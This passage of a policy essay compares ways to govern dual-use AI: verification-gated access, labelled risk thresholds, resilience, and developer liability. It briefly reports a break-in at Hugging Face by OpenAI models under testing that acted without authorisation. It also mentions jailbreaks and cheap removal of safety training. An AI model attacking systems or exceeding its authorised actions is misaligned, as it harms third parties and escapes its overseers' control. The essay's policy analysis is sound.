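A tie could also avoid burdening harmless users. Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, suggests asking users for verification only when the model would otherwise refuse. Honest users are then no worse off, since they can either accept the refusal or prove who they are. He estimates that even a crude system that required verification for every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85 per cent of queries.

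That figure is an average over all users, but the burden would fall repeatedly on the same people, such as virology students. Wybitul acknowledges that researchers in countries without recognised certificates could lose access and that linking people's identities to their questions creates a risk of surveillance.

A common objection is that one model can be at different levels in different fields, such as level 4 for poetry and level 2 for virology. Wybitul responds by classifying outputs instead of models. In his example, anyone can get basic biology information, gene-editing protocols require an identity check, and details of viral surface proteins require a biosafety certificate. This approach also hinders attackers who split a forbidden question into innocent-looking parts, because the system refuses uncertain requests by default.

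It works well for specialised knowledge, provided the classifier recognises the category, but it doesn't help with a phishing email made of ordinary sentences. His example also mixes up the remedies, because a biosafety certificate mainly shows that someone can avoid accidents, while the attackers he wants to stop are malicious. A label on each category would make that mismatch easier to notice.

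Safeguards can also change a model's level, as with Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A company can therefore rate each version as released, and again whenever the safeguards change or someone finds a serious jailbreak. It should rate open-weight models without safeguards. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers undid an open model's safety training for less than $200.

The third objection is that developers would game the categories. A developer that wants a public release has a reason to call its model safe unless used maliciously, or to avoid looking for harm from careless use. If the default entry is "not ruled out", the developer gains nothing by not looking. Toh and Jain would also have the regulating body audit the developer's declaration of purpose, and a declared purpose could never lower a tier. Developers can game capability thresholds too, for instance with weak tests, so this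 objection doesn't favour the present system. But a company with five thresholds would have 15 entries to fill in, and it could slant any of them.

Labelled thresholds are the best of the three designs, mainly because they can classify one model as dangerous for several reasons at once. Their reliability still depends on the quality of the evidence behind them.

### The case for resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor would probably object to all three designs, because each relies on controlling access to models. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare AI to electricity and the internet, and argue that people can keep control of it without drastic policies. They oppose "nonproliferation", or limiting how many people can get powerful AI. They prefer resilience, or preparing so that shocks do less damage. They would usually leave control with the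 people and businesses closest to the use.

They worry that nonproliferation creates single points of failure. If a society's safety depends on keeping an ability secret, one leak or a cheaper way of training models can undo it. If many products rely on the same few models, an attacker who finds a weakness in one can exploit them all, much as worms spread through computers running Windows in the 2000s.

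Narayanan and Kapoor also think that calling a whole field "high-risk" may be a category error. In insurance, software that reads scanned forms is fairly harmless, while software that makes decisions about people can affect their lives. This is a strong argument against giving a general model a single level, and a weaker one against labelled thresholds, which apply to particular abilities. Even a single ability, though, can have both trivial and dangerous uses.

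They think defences outside the model can help against every source of harm. They expect poor safety practices to cause accidents mostly where people adopt the technology, which gives local regulators a reason to act. Email filters and checks on DNA orders can stop attackers whichever model they use. Hardened infrastructure also helps protect against a model that acts contrary to its users' wishes. They also argue that a system would have to behave well in unimportant jobs before anyone trusted it with important ones.

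The break-in at Hugging Face supports only part of this argument. OpenAI was still testing the models when they attacked the company, so gradual adoption gave no protection. But Hugging Face's own security team detected and stopped the intrusion, which is the kind of defence Narayanan and Kapoor want more of.

In their 2026 follow-up for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they say a government restriction needs a stronger justification if it acts on anticipated harm, burdens people who aren't responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. The June order against Anthropic arguably did all three. Labelled thresholds could help a government meet this standard by requiring it to say which harm it expected and from whom. The labels would also show when a restriction was the wrong tool, for example if the entry for malicious users was "minor".

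Thresholds can support resilience by giving defenders advance notice of which abilities are coming, even if the company can restrict those abilities for only a few months.

### Making the developer pay

Unlike these schemes, liability doesn't require anyone to sort models in advance. A court decides after the harm who should pay, and the prospect of paying gives developers a reason to be careful.

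In most American injury cases, the victim has to prove negligence, meaning that the defendant failed to take reasonable care. A few activities, such as blasting with dynamite, fall under strict liability, where the defendant pays however careful it was. Under the modern rule, set out in Lewis & Clark Law School's *Strict Liability*, an activity qualifies if it isn't in common usage and poses a serious, predictable danger of injury or damage "even when reasonable care is exercised by all actors". In one of the school's examples, a farmer burns dry straw, and about one such fire in ten spreads to a neighbour's land despite every reasonable precaution.

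Strict liability is for risks that remain after everyone has been careful. If a technology is safe with care on Crawford's scale, reasonable care removes most of the risk, so negligence is the natural rule. Strict liability doesn't obviously cover malice either, because a terrorist isn't taking reasonable care. Ramakrishnan reports in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that courts have generally refused to apply the rule to companies that sell dangerous items, such as guns, because the danger comes from how buyers misuse them.

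Strict liability fits unauthorised model actions better, since a model may overstep even when its developer and user are both careful. A week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, Porcaro argued in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (2026) that developers of advanced AI should be strictly liable because it creates a risk to digital infrastructure that nobody can fully remove. He concedes that the rule traditionally covers injuries and property damage, whereas the models took data. OpenAI could also cite its belief that its normal customer safeguards, which staff had left off, would have prevented the attack. If that belief is correct, care would have been enough, and a court should treat the case as negligence.

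The "common usage" condition is another obstacle because AI is now so widely used, though very few people run hacking tests on models with reduced refusals. *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Sykes, 2007) quotes an older, more flexible version of the rule. It lists six factors for a court to consider, including how common the activity is and whether its dangers outweigh its value to the community.

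Supporters of strict liability think negligence is too narrow a test. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* points out that after a car crash, a court considers whether the driver was speeding or texting, but not whether he needed such a large car. A court might likewise examine a developer's precautions without considering whether it should have released a poorly understood model at all.

Ramakrishnan mostly prefers negligence liability, because AI models benefit many people in ways their developers can't charge for. Suppose a model teaches a beginner to program, and he later uses that skill to rob a digital wallet. Under a general rule of strict liability, the developer would have to pay for the theft, and would respond by making its models refuse far more than they should. Limiting the rule to "abnormally dangerous" abilities brings back the problem of drawing thresholds. The ability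 to attack a power grid without human help presumably qualifies, but it's unclear whether the ability to find flaws in complicated code, or in simple code, would too.

Ramakrishnan would instead let a jury infer negligence, without further proof, when a model does something that would closely resemble a crime or deliberate wrong if a person did it. A company in Hugging Face's position wouldn't have to reconstruct what went wrong inside OpenAI. This seems to suit unauthorised actions better than declaring all advanced AI abnormally dangerous.

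Legislatures can set aside the courts' conditions. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on extreme risks, presents a model bill in *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026). The bill would make developers of the largest models strictly liable for events that kill at least 100 people, seriously injure at least 500, cause at least $1 billion in property damage or significantly disrupt critical infrastructure. Developers couldn't avoid liability by arguing that the model acted on its own. If they published the weights, they would remain liable for five years for foreseeable catastrophes caused by altered versions.

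Under the bill, whether the developer pays for harm on that scale depends little on whether carelessness, malice or the model itself caused it. The bill exempts users and businesses that deploy models from the new liability, but existing negligence law would still apply to them. The Hugging Face break-in would almost certainly be too small for the new liability to apply.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) opposes this approach, arguing that American law largely protects providers of platform technologies from claims over misuse, and that any liability regime for frontier AI would probably become strict liability in practice.

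Liability also deters less when the possible harm exceeds what a company can pay. A company with $500 billion can lose no more from a $10 trillion pandemic than from a $500 billion disaster. Ramakrishnan warns that the threat of lawsuits may also discourage developers from investigating and disclosing their models' risks. That would be a particular problem for labelled thresholds, because plaintiffs could use a company's own entry of "serious" as evidence against it. Ramakrishnan therefore wants government bodies or independent experts to make sure developers look for these risks before anyone gets hurt.
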